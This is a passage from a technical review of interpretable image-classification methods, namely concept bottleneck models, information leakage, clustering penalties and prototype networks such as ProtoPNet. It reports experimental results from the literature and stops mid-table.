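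The classifier may get information from the text that a human reader would miss. The question generator starts from image features, and in the last phase of training only success at the task shapes its questions. It could, for instance, learn to ask about colour whenever a bus is present, and the classifier could then detect the bus from the question alone. The experiments don't rule this out, and the questions did change with the task. The word "color" appeared in 42 per cent of the dialogues for classification and 85 per cent of those for search.

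To test whether people could find the classifier's mistakes, Bucher and colleagues showed users 1,000 randomly chosen test images with their generated text. For each of the 80 labels, users could mark the object as missing from the text, wrongly included or correctly handled. The classifier had missed 614 objects in these images and reported 588 that were absent. Users flagged 379 misses, 308 of them correctly, and 485 false alarms, 213 of them correctly. They found 50 per cent of the misses and 36 per cent of the false alarms, and 60 per cent of their flags were right.

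Discarding the flagged labels raised the mAP from 54.3 to 84.2 per cent while keeping 96 per cent of the labels. Discarding the 7 per cent of labels the classifier was least confident about raised it only to 66.1 per cent. These results show that people can trace many errors to faulty text. They are weaker evidence that the method would be a practical safeguard, because the users could see the photograph and could have named the objects without the system.

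A person can also edit the text. In one example, Bucher and colleagues changed an answer from zebras to cows and increased the number of animals by one, and the search returned different images.

### Seventy parts and materials

A caption discards the layout of the image, which a network needs to label every pixel. Losch and colleagues kept the layout by using 1 × 1 convolutions. At each position, such a layer computes 70 weighted sums, one per concept, using only that position's 1,024 channel values.

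Of the 70 concepts, 59 are parts, such as a car's wheel or a person's leg, and 11 are materials, such as brick, rubber and skin. The two groups have separate training losses because the same pixel can show both a wheel and rubber. The list leaves out whole objects such as "car" because predicting them would only move the final task to an earlier layer.

Losch and colleagues train the model in two phases. They first freeze the original network and train only the 70 weighted sums, using Broden+, a collection of images with outlined parts and materials. They then freeze the bottleneck and retrain the layers after it on Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 classes. They tried several bottleneck positions in two networks, PSPNet and MS-OCRNet. The scores are segmentation mIoU, in per cent.

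| Position of the bottleneck | Channels replaced | PSPNet | MS-OCRNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 77.6 | 79.6 |
| After stage 3 | 512 | 76.4 | 78.2 |
| After stage 4 | 1,024 | 77.4 | 77.8 |
| After stage 5 | 2,048 | | 77.3 |
| After the pyramid module | 4,096 | 74.7 | |

PSPNet's pyramid module, just before the final classification, combines information from regions of different sizes. Even there, the network lost only 2.9 points when it used less than 2 per cent of the channels.

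The result depends on the number of concepts in the list. *Interpretability Beyond Classification Output* (Losch, Fritz and Schiele, 2019), an earlier study with a slightly different training procedure, varied this number for a bottleneck after the pyramid module. The mIoU was 76.4 per cent with all 377 available concepts, 72.8 with 70, 65.1 with 36 and 26.0 with 6. With 6 concepts, the network still labelled 82.1 per cent of the pixels correctly. The two scores can differ because mIoU gives rare and common classes equal weight.

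They also compared concepts they considered relevant to street scenes with randomly chosen irrelevant ones. Relevant concepts gave better pixel accuracy when the list was short, but at 86 concepts the difference was negligible. They suggest that a list that long holds more concepts than the task needs. But if irrelevant concepts work as well as relevant ones, good accuracy cannot show that the network uses each channel for the concept it is named after.

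Removing concepts is a more direct test. The 2019 study set all positive activations of the building-related channels to zero and ran the network on the Cityscapes validation images. With the bottleneck at block 4 (stage 4 in the table), the IoU for buildings fell from 91.4 to 0.0 per cent, while the IoU for cars fell only from 93.9 to 93.2. With the bottleneck after the pyramid module, the IoU for buildings was still 25.5 per cent after the same removal, so the other channels carried some information about buildings.

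The removals also affected related classes. Without the building channels at block 4, the IoU for walls fell from 51.4 to 2.8 per cent, and without the car channels, the IoU for trucks fell from 81.1 to 5.6 per cent. Some overlap makes sense, since trucks, like cars, have wheels and windscreens. Setting a channel to zero removes everything in it, so the test shows that the network needs the building channels to recognise buildings, but not that those channels carry only building concepts.

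The channels helped diagnose errors. The network labelled some construction beacons as people with more than 90 per cent confidence. The "skin" channel at the beacons was more than four standard deviations above its average, probably because of their colour. In another case, the network labelled a person in a doorway as a building. The channels for leg, foot and torso had hardly responded, so the information had apparently been lost before the bottleneck. The two errors would need different repairs, but the final labels alone do not distinguish them.

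### Concept bottleneck models

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its general form and its usual name. The prediction for an input x is

ŷ = f(g(x))

The function g turns the input x into k concept values, ĉ = g(x), and f turns those values into the prediction ŷ. To convert an ordinary network, one resizes a layer to k units and adds a loss that compares each unit with its concept label. Only the training images need concept labels.

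Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the two parts. In independent training, g learns to predict the concepts and f learns to predict the label from their true values. In sequential training, g comes first and f learns from its predictions. Joint training adjusts both at once to minimise

label loss + λ × concept loss

A small λ favours an accurate label over accurate concepts, and λ = 0 would give an ordinary network.

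They tested the models on two tasks. The first was to grade the severity of arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, using ten concepts such as bone spurs and the narrowing of the joint space. The sequential and joint models had a root-mean-square error of 0.418 grades, compared with 0.441 for an ordinary network. The second was to identify 200 bird species from 112 attributes such as wing colour. The ordinary network was wrong on 17.5 per cent of the photographs, the joint model on 19.9 per cent and the other two bottleneck models on about 24 per cent. The effect of a bottleneck on accuracy therefore depends on the task. Radiologists use the ten X-ray concepts to assign the grade, so it isn't surprising that those concepts were enough.

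The design lets a user correct a concept and see how the prediction changes. Suppose f computes severity as 0.2 + 0.5 × narrowing + 0.7 × spur, and g predicts 1 for narrowing and 2 for spur. The predicted severity is then 2.1. A radiologist who recognises the apparent spur as a flaw in the image can change the 2 to 0, which lowers the prediction to 0.7. This correction changes only a value inside the model, so it doesn't predict what would happen to the patient if a surgeon removed a spur.

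Koh and colleagues simulated such a user by copying in the true values from the dataset. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts reduced the typical error from more than 0.4 to about 0.3 grades. For birds, the sequential and joint models pass on unbounded scores instead of yes-or-no values, so Koh and colleagues copied in the 95th percentile of the score's training values for "yes" and the 5th for "no". Corrections reduced the error here too, but a large reduction required correcting several groups of attributes.

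The bird results are optimistic, as Koh and colleagues acknowledge. They gave every bird of a species the same attributes, chosen by majority vote, and assumed that the user made no mistakes. A correction therefore gave the model a fact about the species it was meant to predict, which might not match the bird in the photograph.

Corrections didn't always help. A joint X-ray model with λ = 0.01, which heavily favoured the label, did slightly worse when given the true concept values. Replacing the small three-layer network for f with a single weighted sum also made corrections less effective, although accuracy beforehand was similar. Koh and colleagues couldn't explain this. They conclude that concept and label accuracy are not enough to predict whether corrections will work.

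### How a concept score can carry other information

One explanation for the failed corrections is leakage, the presence of information in a concept's component that doesn't belong to the concept. The argument that this can happen has four premises:

1. Training requires only that one can recover the concept from its component.
2. The component is a real number, so it can take many more values than a yes-or-no concept.
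3. The listed concepts rarely determine the label completely, so more information about the image would improve the predictions.
4. The training loss does not penalise the additional information.

A component can therefore predict its concept perfectly and still carry other information. Its name then describes only part of what the later layers use, and changing the component changes more than the concept.

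A model might have to tell cars from buses using the single concept "has wheels". Both have wheels, so the true concept value can't distinguish them, and with equal numbers of each the model should be right half the time. But if g outputs 0.9 for cars and 0.7 for buses, f can place a boundary at 0.8 and get every label right. Concept accuracy is still 100 per cent if values above 0.5 count as "yes". If a user then confirms that a bus has wheels by setting the concept value to 1, the model's prediction changes from "bus" to "car".

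*Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) measures leakage as the amount by which a model's accuracy exceeds that of the best possible predictor using the true concepts, which is 50 percentage points in the example. Other measures compare amounts of information. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) uses the term task leakage when a predicted concept reveals more about the label than the true concept does, as in the example. Inter-concept leakage occurs when a component reveals more about another concept than the true values would.

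Sometimes the labels make it impossible to learn the concepts separately. Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2024), in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?*, trained models on pictures of three playing cards, with the cards as concepts and the poker hand as the label. In one version of the dataset, the two, three and four of hearts always appeared together. The model predicted the concepts with 99.99 per cent accuracy, but for most of them it relied on parts of the image other than the right card. When the cards appeared in varied combinations, the right card usually received 70 to 80 per cent of the positive relevance. Furby and colleagues measured relevance with saliency maps, so the exact shares depend on the method, but the contrast between the datasets is clear. They conclude that accurate concept labels and varied combinations are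 both critical.

The second premise suggests a simple remedy, which is to pass on only yes-or-no values, but this can reduce accuracy. Losch and colleagues trained their bottleneck with softmax but passed the raw scores to the next layer. When they passed on the softmax shares instead, the mIoU after the pyramid module fell from 74.7 to 43.0 per cent. Softmax removes the overall level of the scores and tends to shrink all but the largest, so the later layers may have relied on details that the concept names don't describe. The retraining may also have worked less well with softmax, and the comparison doesn't show which explanation is right.

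### Minimal concept bottleneck models

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage results from how these models are defined. Ordinary training makes each component sufficient, meaning that it keeps all the information about its concept. A true bottleneck would also make it minimal, so that it keeps nothing else. In the worst case, a component could encode the whole image and still satisfy the ordinary loss. The title is correct if "bottleneck" means a limit on information, though these models can still have few dimensions and named components.

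For a component z_j with concept c_j and image x, they state the missing requirement as

I(z_j; x | c_j) = 0

The left side is the information that the component gives about the image to someone who already knows the concept. It was above zero in the example of cars and buses, because someone who already knew about the wheels could still learn from the value 0.7 that the image showed a bus.

Almudévar and colleagues add a loss that pushes this quantity towards zero. Their model learns to predict the concept from the component, as an ordinary model does, but the added loss also compares the component with a target that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, the target is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. During training, the model also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each component. With these settings, the penalty for each component is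 γ/2 times the squared distance between its value before noise and the target, where γ is a weight.

If a model gave cars a value of 4 and buses a value of 2, each would incur a penalty of 0.5 × γ. Despite the noise, a boundary at 3 would still classify 84 per cent of the vehicles correctly. If the penalty moved the values to 3.1 and 2.9, the same boundary would classify only 54 per cent correctly. The targets also make interventions simpler, since a user can set the concept to "yes" by entering 3 instead of using a percentile from the training data.

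To measure leakage, Almudévar and colleagues left some known properties of the images off the concept list. They tested how well another network could predict those properties from the components, beyond what could be predicted from the listed concepts. The table gives this additional information as a percentage of the total uncertainty about the omitted properties. In each pair, the first figure is for an ordinary concept bottleneck model and the second is for the minimal version with the strongest penalty.

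| Dataset | Leakage (%) | Label accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (objects with controlled properties) | 28.1 → 0.0 | 99.9 → 24.9 |
| Shapes3D (computer-generated shapes) | 18.1 → 0.0 | 100.0 → 30.1 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5 → 17.6 | 73.8 → 70.5 |
| CUB (birds) | 3.8 → 2.4 | 77.6 → 73.5 |
| AwA2 (animals) | 1.4 → 0.7 | 91.1 → 88.7 |

The first two rows are the clearest evidence that leakage can matter. The ordinary models predicted every concept with 100 per cent accuracy and almost never got the label wrong, although the listed concepts carried little information about the label. Two other kinds of model that pass on only yes-or-no concept values also fell to 24.2 per cent on MPI3D and 29.7 on Shapes3D. Most of the ordinary models' accuracy must therefore have come from information outside the concepts. Someone who inspected the named components would have found no errors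 but misunderstood how the model reached its answer.

Almudévar and colleagues designed these two tasks with an incomplete concept list, so the results show what can happen but not how common it is. On photographs, leakage was lower for birds and animals, and the remedy was less effective. It removed only about a twentieth of the leakage on CIFAR-10, and the improvement on birds was not much larger than the variation between runs. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that removing all the extra information remains difficult for varied images. Concept accuracy fell by at most half a point on the three photographic datasets.

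The measure can also miss leakage. With the weakest penalty on Shapes3D, it fell to 2.5 per cent, but the model still got every label right. The measure covers only the properties the researchers chose to leave out, and a component may encode the label itself without revealing those properties.

Ordinary models also kept information that was useless for the task. On Shapes3D, their components removed 20.6 per cent of the uncertainty about orientation, which doesn't affect the label. The minimal models' components removed none of it at any strength of penalty. Leakage can therefore occur even when training doesn't reward it, perhaps because nothing makes the encoder discard the information. This matters for sequential training and for the bottleneck of Losch and colleagues, where the final task never adjusts the concept scores. The scores in that bottleneck are weighted sums of channels that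 had already learned to label street scenes, so they could have carried over other information about the scene.

In the intervention tests, the error of ordinary models sometimes rose as the user corrected more concepts. Minimal models with a weak or medium penalty benefited most, especially when the user corrected only some of the concepts. On AwA2, where there was little leakage to begin with, the methods performed almost equally well.

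### Information outside the concept list

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* comes closest to a reply. It accepts the observation of Almudévar and colleagues that accurate concept predictions don't guarantee an effective bottleneck but, as its title indicates, defends leakage. It notes that some models let the label predictor bypass the concepts, and that forcing these models to use only the bottleneck can make them much worse at the task.

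The disagreement is partly about what the model is for. Almudévar and colleagues say that the lower accuracy isn't a disadvantage, because it shows that the predictions depend less on unlisted information. That is reasonable for a user who needs to know that a diagnosis rests on the listed signs. It is less convincing if the list leaves out real evidence, such as a relevant sign that a radiologist forgot to include.

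One compromise is to keep this information in a separate component. Koh and colleagues considered a side channel from the input to the label, and Almudévar and colleagues propose an extra component for future work. Users would then know which part had no name. But Koh and colleagues point out that a side channel may also carry information about the listed concepts, so correcting a concept would no longer correct everything that depends on it.

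A bypass can also make a leakage score misleading. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) computed task leakage for several designs in a single training run. An ordinary concept bottleneck model scored 0.0523, while an energy-based model scored 0.0017, close to the ideal of zero. But the energy-based model predicted the label from the image rather than from its concepts, so its concept values did not explain the prediction, even though they showed little leakage.

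Another option is to use a longer list of concepts, which leaves out less information. Oikarinen and colleagues made this easier by doing without human concept labels. They asked GPT-3, a language model, for the important features of each class. They then used CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture, to train each component to respond to images that match its concept. After training, they removed components that matched their concept poorly. The resulting network for ImageNet reached 71.95 per cent accuracy, compared with 76.13 per cent for the ordinary network.

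Automatic labels can be wrong about what is visible. Furby and colleagues mention one such label, "long tail with white stripes", on a picture of a bird whose tail was hidden.

A long list of concepts also does little to limit the information that gets through. *Concept Flow Models* (2026) proves that if a linear classifier could already separate the classes, even random concept directions will very probably keep them separable once the number of directions is proportional to the number of image features. As a remedy, the paper arranges the decisions in a tree and gives each branching point its own small set of concepts. The total number of random concepts needed to keep every decision separable would then grow with the number of branching points.

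The network of Oikarinen and colleagues has 4,505 concepts for 2,048 features, more than enough to preserve all the information in the features. Its main restriction is in the final layer, where each class uses only 25 to 35 concepts. A network with the same restriction but unnamed features reached 74.35 per cent accuracy. Using named concepts therefore lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and the remaining accuracy is not evidence that the components represent the concepts they are named after.

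## Clusters and prototypes learned without concept labels

Annotating concepts takes time, and the choice of concepts reflects someone's guess about what the network needs. Several methods instead let the network form its own groups during training, using only the task labels. A person can then name the groups by looking at examples.

### Three ways to cluster the same activations

Liao, Schwing and colleagues (2016), in *Learning Deep Parsimonious Representations*, added a penalty that pulls a layer's activations towards a limited number of cluster centres. They based it on k-means, a standard method that assigns each data point to the nearest of K centres and then moves each centre to the average of its points. Training minimises

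L + λR

where L is the ordinary loss of the task, λ is a weight and R is the penalty:

R = 1/(2NCHW) × Σ_i ‖x_i − μ_i‖²

N is the number of images the network processes in one training step, C is the number of channels, and H and W are the height and width of the grid. Each x_i is a list of activations, and μ_i is the centre nearest to it.

The three versions of the penalty divide the block of activations into lists differently. For ten images and a layer with four channels on an 8 by 8 grid, the block has 2,560 numbers, which the versions arrange as follows.

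| Version | What one row contains | Table for ten images |
|---|---|---|
| Sample clustering | Everything the layer computes for one image | 10 rows of 256 |
| Spatial clustering | All channel values at one position in one image | 640 rows of 4 |
| Channel co-clustering | One channel's activation map for one image | 40 rows of 64 |

Sample clustering groups whole images, and spatial clustering groups recurring image parts. Channel co-clustering groups maps that are active in the same places, even if their filters detect different patterns. Its cluster centres resemble the templates of Zhang and colleagues, except that training determines their shape.

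Spatial clustering can produce readable groups without making any channel readable. In the earlier example of three mixed channels, a cat's head produced the values (4, 4, 0), a leg (4, 0, 4) and a wheel (0, 4, 4). Three centres with these values would reduce the penalty to zero, although each channel would still respond to two things. A person would have to inspect the clusters instead of the channels.

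Liao and colleagues update the centres as the network trains. At each step, the procedure assigns every row to the nearest centre, averages the rows in each cluster and moves the centre part of the way towards that average. It occasionally replaces centres that have been assigned few rows with rows from the current images, favouring rows far from any centre.

They presented the penalty partly as a way to stop a network from fitting its training images too closely. Dropout, a common method with the same purpose, randomly switches off units during training. The table gives test accuracy, in per cent, on two collections of small photographs, one with 10 classes and the other with 100.

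| | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.32 | 46.21 |
| Dropout | 77.45 | 48.70 |
| Sample clustering | 81.05 | 50.50 |
| Spatial clustering | 81.02 | 50.18 |
| Channel co-clustering | 80.65 | 49.80 |

All three versions helped by about the same amount, so someone inspecting the network could choose the version that groups what they want to look at. On the CUB bird photographs, AlexNet reached 61.77 per cent with sample clustering, against 58.75 per cent in earlier work with the same network.

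The evidence that the clusters are readable is weaker. On CIFAR-100, Liao and colleagues compared clusters of images with the class labels, using a score that is 0 for no agreement and 1 for a perfect match. The penalty raised the score from 0.41 to 0.49, but the network had trained on those same labels. For image parts, they showed the patches nearest to a few selected cluster centres. The bird clusters included beaks and chests, while some of the CIFAR-10 patches were uninformative.

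In the published NIPS reviews of *Learning Deep Parsimonious Representations* (2016), one reviewer pointed out that the penalty R is lowest when all the weights are zero, because all the activations are then equal. The task loss prevents this, but a layer can still reduce R to a quarter by halving all its activations, and the next layer can double its weights to compensate. A low R therefore doesn't by itself show that the clusters are tight. Reviewers also asked how sensitive the method was to its settings. The published values of λ range from 0.00001 for the lower layers of the bird network to 10 for the first layer on CIFAR-100.

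Konforti, Shpigler and colleagues (2021), in *Inference Graphs for CNN Interpretation*, clustered the lists of channel values at each position after training, leaving the network unchanged. They call the clusters visual words and link the words of successive layers by how often they occur together. In one example, words for a monkey's eye and face in a lower layer explain a word for the face in a higher one. They say penalties like that of Liao and colleagues trade accuracy for explainability. The accuracy figures above suggest otherwise, though they come from small or easily overfitted networks that had room to improve.

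Retraining the network may also change the clusters. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) trained networks on broad categories and tested whether clusters of images within a category matched narrower categories that the training labels had left out. Different training runs matched the narrower categories about equally well but assigned the images to clusters very inconsistently. A name that fits a cluster in one network may therefore fit no cluster in another. These networks were trained without a clustering penalty, and adding one might make the assignments more stable.

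### Prototypes taken from training images

A cluster centre is an average and may not correspond to any real image. *This Looks Like That* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced the prototypical part network, or ProtoPNet, which ties each of its reference vectors, called prototypes, to a patch of a real photograph. The network classifies an image by comparing parts of the image with these prototypes. It needs class labels, such as bird species, but no labels for parts.

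The network processes an image in four steps:

1. Convolutional layers turn a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels into a 7 by 7 grid with 128, 256 or 512 channels. The list of channel values at one position is a latent patch, where "latent" refers to the network's internal representation.
2. The network computes the squared distance d² between each prototype and each of the 49 latent patches and converts it into a similarity score, log[(d² + 1) / (d² + ε)].
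3. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
4. A final linear layer adds up these scores, with weights, to give a total for each class.

The small constant ε keeps the score finite when the distance is zero. In one of Chen and colleagues' examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scored 3.954 against a prototype for the head of that species and 1.447 against one for the head of a Brewer's sparrow. If ε is negligible, these scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.31.

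The bird network has ten prototypes for each of 200 species, 2,000 in all, which is more than the number of channels it started with. A person can still check a single decision by looking at the ten prototypes of the predicted species, and perhaps those of the next most likely species.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the convolutional layers and the prototypes to minimise

classification loss + λ₁ × Clst + λ₂ × Sep

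The cluster cost, Clst, is the smallest squared distance between any patch of a training image and any prototype of the image's own class, averaged over the training images. The separation cost, Sep, is the same average for prototypes of other classes, with the sign reversed. If an image's smallest squared distance were 0.02 for its own class and 0.31 for other classes, it would contribute 0.02 to Clst and −0.31 to Sep. Training can lower the loss by moving the image's patches closer to a prototype of its own class or further from those of other classes.

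Spatial k-means pulls every position in the image towards a centre, whereas the cluster cost requires only one position to be near one prototype. Neither cost requires a species' ten prototypes to represent different parts. In Chen and colleagues' examples, the three prototypes nearest to a Florida jay are all wings, and the three nearest to a cardinal are all heads.

The second stage, projection, replaces each prototype with the nearest latent patch from the training images of its class. Each prototype can then be shown as part of a training image. Chen and colleagues enlarge the prototype's similarity map to the size of that image and draw the smallest rectangle containing the top 5 per cent of the map's values.

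They also prove that projection leaves a correct prediction unchanged if the prototypes move only a little and the two highest class totals are far enough apart. With ten prototypes per class, the required gap is more than 20 × log 2, or about 13.9. The predicted probability of the right species would have to be more than a million times that of the runner-up, so the theorem covers few uncertain cases, and measured accuracy is a better guide to whether projection harms predictions.

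The third stage adjusts only the final linear layer. In the first stage, each prototype has a weight of 1 for its own class and −0.5 for every other class. The third stage penalises the size of the weights to other classes, which pushes them towards zero. This makes the network rely less on reasoning such as "this is species B because it doesn't look like species A". For a red-bellied woodpecker, the head prototype scored 6.499 and the wing prototype 4.392. With weights of 1, they would add 10.891 to the total for that species.

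Chen and colleagues compared six ProtoPNets against the same networks without the prototype layer. The table gives the average accuracy over three runs, in per cent, on photographs cropped around the bird.

| Underlying network | Unmodified | ProtoPNet | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6 | 76.1 | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 75.1 | 78.0 | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3 | 79.2 | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5 | 78.0 | −3.5 |
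| DenseNet-121 | 80.5 | 80.2 | −0.3 |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2 | 80.1 | −2.1 |

Prototypes raised the accuracy of the two weakest networks and reduced that of the rest. Adding up the class totals of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 per cent but gave a person three times as many prototypes to inspect. The three networks that Chen and colleagues tested on whole photographs scored 4 to 6 points lower than on the crops.

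The prototypes have no names. Chen and colleagues report that the patches nearest to a prototype generally show the same thing, such as the yellow stripe on a golden-winged warbler's wing, but they give examples of this rather than a count. Some prototypes represent background, and the method can remove these automatically because their nearest patches come from a mixture of classes.

### Latent distance and visible similarity

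ProtoPNet explains a classification by showing two patches side by side, and a person has to work out what they have in common. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that this works only if patches with similar latent vectors also look similar to people, and patches that look similar also have similar vectors. The distances between vectors come from an ordinary convolutional network whose outputs people can't interpret. If two vectors are close for a reason a person can't see, the patches mislead them about why the model matched them.

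Hoffmann and colleagues tested each direction on the CUB birds. They first looked for patches that look different but have similar vectors. They changed the pixels of correctly classified photographs by at most 8/255 of the full brightness range, too little for a person to notice. They chose the changes so that a prototype would match a different place better than its original one. In one example, a prototype of a bird's head then matched the bird's stomach.

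They tried this on 200 random photographs, using the five prototypes that matched each photograph most strongly, and counted a success if it worked for at least one of the five. It succeeded for 99.5 per cent of the photographs with ResNet-18 and 93.0 per cent with ResNet-34. In the examples they display, the network still predicted the right species, so a user who checked only the label would not have noticed anything wrong.

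The other experiment started from patches that look alike. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 species with JPEG at 20 per cent quality, a change people can barely see. The ResNet-18 version was right 80.19 per cent of the time when the test photographs of those species were compressed in the same way, but only 44.75 per cent of the time when they were uncompressed. Similarity scores also fell sharply. The two test sets differ only in the images of those 100 species, so accuracy on them must have fallen by about 70 percentage points.

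The network had evidently learned to use traces of compression as a sign of certain species, and the prototype pictures did not show this. This is the more serious problem in practice because it can arise without an attacker. A hospital could create the same problem by imaging healthy and sick patients on different machines. Hoffmann and colleagues make a similar point about medical images, where people are less likely than with birds to notice that an explanation is wrong.

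The explanations are still partly faithful, because ProtoPNet does use the similarity scores, and the lower scores correctly reflected weaker evidence after the compression traces disappeared. But the pictures do not adequately explain the scores. A person who sees two heads side by side will assume that the match concerns the shape or colour of the head, but the score does not indicate which property of the patch mattered.

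*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020), which appeared before these experiments, adds further explanations to the prototypes that ProtoPNet has learned. This could help to close the gap if the explanations cover the right property. Checking only colour and shape, for example, would not reveal an effect of compression.

Hoffmann and colleagues tried to fix the problem by training on images with small adversarial changes. This reduced the success rate of the first attack to 34.0 per cent for ResNet-18 and 27.0 per cent for ResNet-34. But accuracy on normal photographs also fell, from 75.8 to 56.3 per cent for ResNet-18 and from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for ResNet-34.

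Compressing a random half of the training images, regardless of species, reduced accuracy much less. The three networks were between 76.3 and 77.7 per cent accurate on uncompressed photographs, compared with 75.8 to 79.6 per cent for ordinary ProtoPNets. The similarity scores also became steadier, though not completely steady. Someone has to suspect that compression is a problem before they can apply this remedy.

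Later designs build such variations into the method. *Birds look like cars* (Baniecki and Biecek, 2025) describes PIP-Net, a 2023 design that trains on pairs of altered versions of the same image. Each channel acts as a prototype, and softmax turns the channel values at each position into shares. To calculate the alignment loss for a position, PIP-Net multiplies the two versions' shares channel by channel, adds the products and takes the negative logarithm of the sum. If both versions give two channels shares of 0.9 and 0.1, the sum is 0.82 and the loss is 0.20. If one version reverses the shares, the sum is 0.18 and the loss is 1.71. The loss therefore encourages prototypes that stay consistent under the alterations, but it has no direct effect on how they respond to other differences.

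Baniecki and Biecek also illustrated the original objection with ProtoViT, a prototype network built on a vision transformer (a newer kind of image network). They trained it to classify birds, then replaced its prototypes with the closest latent patches from photographs of cars. The network still identified bird species with 85 per cent accuracy, but its explanations matched parts of birds with parts of cars.

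Choosing the patches carefully mattered, because a simpler version that assigned car photographs to bird species at random performed worse. An ordinary user would encounter such a network only if someone had tampered with it, but the explanation for the result also applies to networks without tampering. Projection preserves accuracy when the new vector is close to the old one, whatever the photograph behind the new vector shows. High accuracy after projection is therefore not evidence that the picture represents what the prototype detects.

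The picture can also mark the wrong part of the photograph. Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, note that other researchers have criticised how ProtoPNet marks its patches. They use a method that traces the similarity score back through the network to the pixels. Their software library has 22 measures for evaluating prototype networks, 13 of them new. They apply the measures to ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and a third design, ProtoPool. One of their four datasets has different backgrounds in the training and test photographs, so that they can check whether the prototypes concentrate on the animal.

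Schlinge and colleagues think such networks are not yet reliable enough to assist human decisions, partly because users tend to read their own expectations into the explanations. This fits the experiments with birds and cars, where users' interpretation of a match was always the weak point.

### One active channel at each position

In the unsupervised semantic bottleneck of Losch and colleagues, each channel acts as a cluster. Later layers receive only the choice of channel, whereas in a network with a k-means penalty they receive all the activations, including every deviation from the cluster centre.

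The bottleneck consists of one or more parallel groups of channels. At each position, a group computes weighted sums of the original channels and turns them into shares with softmax. Training adjusts the bottleneck and the later layers together, using only the class labels of the street scenes, and leaves the earlier layers unchanged. The goal is a one-hot output, in which one channel in each group has a share of 1 and the others have 0.

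Losch and colleagues tried two ways of reaching it. One adds an entropy penalty equal to 0.1 times the average entropy of the shares at each position. The other, temperature annealing, divides the scores by a temperature T before applying softmax and lowers T during training. For scores of 2, 1 and 0, the shares change as follows.

| Temperature | Share 1 | Share 2 | Share 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
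| 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.99995 | 0.00005 | 0.00000 |

The temperature falls from 1 to 0.01, most of it early on. The formula appears to be

T_t = 0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − t/τ)¹⁰

where t is the current step and τ is the number of steps in the schedule. After a tenth of the schedule, T is about 0.36, and halfway through it is 0.011. (The printed formula has the starting temperature in place of the first 0.01, so it would end at 1.)

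Losch and colleagues used an argmax test to check whether the outputs were one-hot. In the trained network, they set the largest share in each group to 1 and the others to 0, then measured performance again without retraining. Performance should change little if the later layers had relied only on the channel with the largest share. The table gives PSPNet's segmentation mIoU, in per cent, before and after this replacement. "4 × 50" means four groups of 50 channels.

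| Position | Channels | Entropy penalty | Temperature annealing |
|---|---|---|---|
| After stage 3 | 2 × 50 | 73.0 → 0.1 | 73.6 → 71.7 |
| After stage 3 | 4 × 50 | 74.0 → 36.7 | 74.7 → 73.3 |
| After stage 4 | 2 × 10 | 75.7 → 32.9 | 75.1 → 75.0 |
| After stage 4 | 2 × 50 | 76.0 → 25.8 | 75.8 → 75.5 |

The two methods looked equally good before the test. After the replacement, the networks with the entropy penalty lost at least half of their score, so they must have used information in the smaller shares.

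Small shares can still carry information when the entropy is low. If one position has shares of 0.98, 0.02 and 0 and another has 0.98, 0 and 0.02, each has an entropy of only 0.14 bits. The next layer can distinguish them by giving the second and third channels large weights, but after the argmax replacement they are identical. Annealing probably prevents this because the small shares are almost exactly zero for most of the later layers' training. Losch and colleagues report results for only one strength of the penalty, so a stronger one might have done better.

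The one-hot output also limits how much information each position can carry, unlike the concept scores of a concept bottleneck model. A group of 50 channels has only 50 possible outputs at a position, or 5.6 bits. Two groups of ten have 100 possible combinations, or 6.6 bits. A single unrounded concept score could hold more than either.

With several groups, however, a concept may be represented by a combination of channels. A head could activate the first channel in both groups, a leg the first channel in group A and the second in group B, and a wheel the second in A and the first in B. The first channel in group A would then stand for both heads and legs, much like a channel in an ordinary network. Only a bottleneck with a single group avoids this overlap.

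Using a single group sometimes lowered accuracy. After stage 4 of PSPNet, one group of 50 channels scored 72.4 per cent, compared with 75.0 per cent for two groups of ten and 77.6 per cent for the unmodified network. After the pyramid module, one group scored 77.5 per cent, compared with 74.7 per cent for the 70 supervised channels there. Two groups scored lower than one group after the pyramid module, so some of these differences may be due to chance. Many channels were never active on the test images. In the single group, 18 of the 50 channels were active after stage 4 and 40 after the pyramid module.

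Losch and colleagues found that a bottleneck after stage 5 of MS-OCRNet had separate channels for roads, buildings, people, riders, and bicycles and motorcycles. These are close to the classes the network has to predict, not to parts or materials, and the AUiC scores fit this pattern. The pattern comes from the training, because if a road and a building activated the same channels, later layers couldn't distinguish them at that position and the task loss would rise. Using the same channels for a car's wheel and door wouldn't raise the loss in this way, since both have the label "car".

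Since the layers before the bottleneck did not change, this result shows that weighted sums of their channels can already separate many of the classes. The original network may not have used these groups to make its decisions.

### Exclusive maps and compact maps

The road and building channels had coherent activation maps, although no part of the training loss concerned the maps' shape. This is because a road usually forms one connected area in a street scene. Low entropy across channels makes maps exclusive, meaning that no two channels are active in the same place, while low entropy across positions makes them compact. Two channels on a row of four positions can show that neither property implies the other.

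| | Channel 1 | Channel 2 | Entropy across positions | Entropy across channels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
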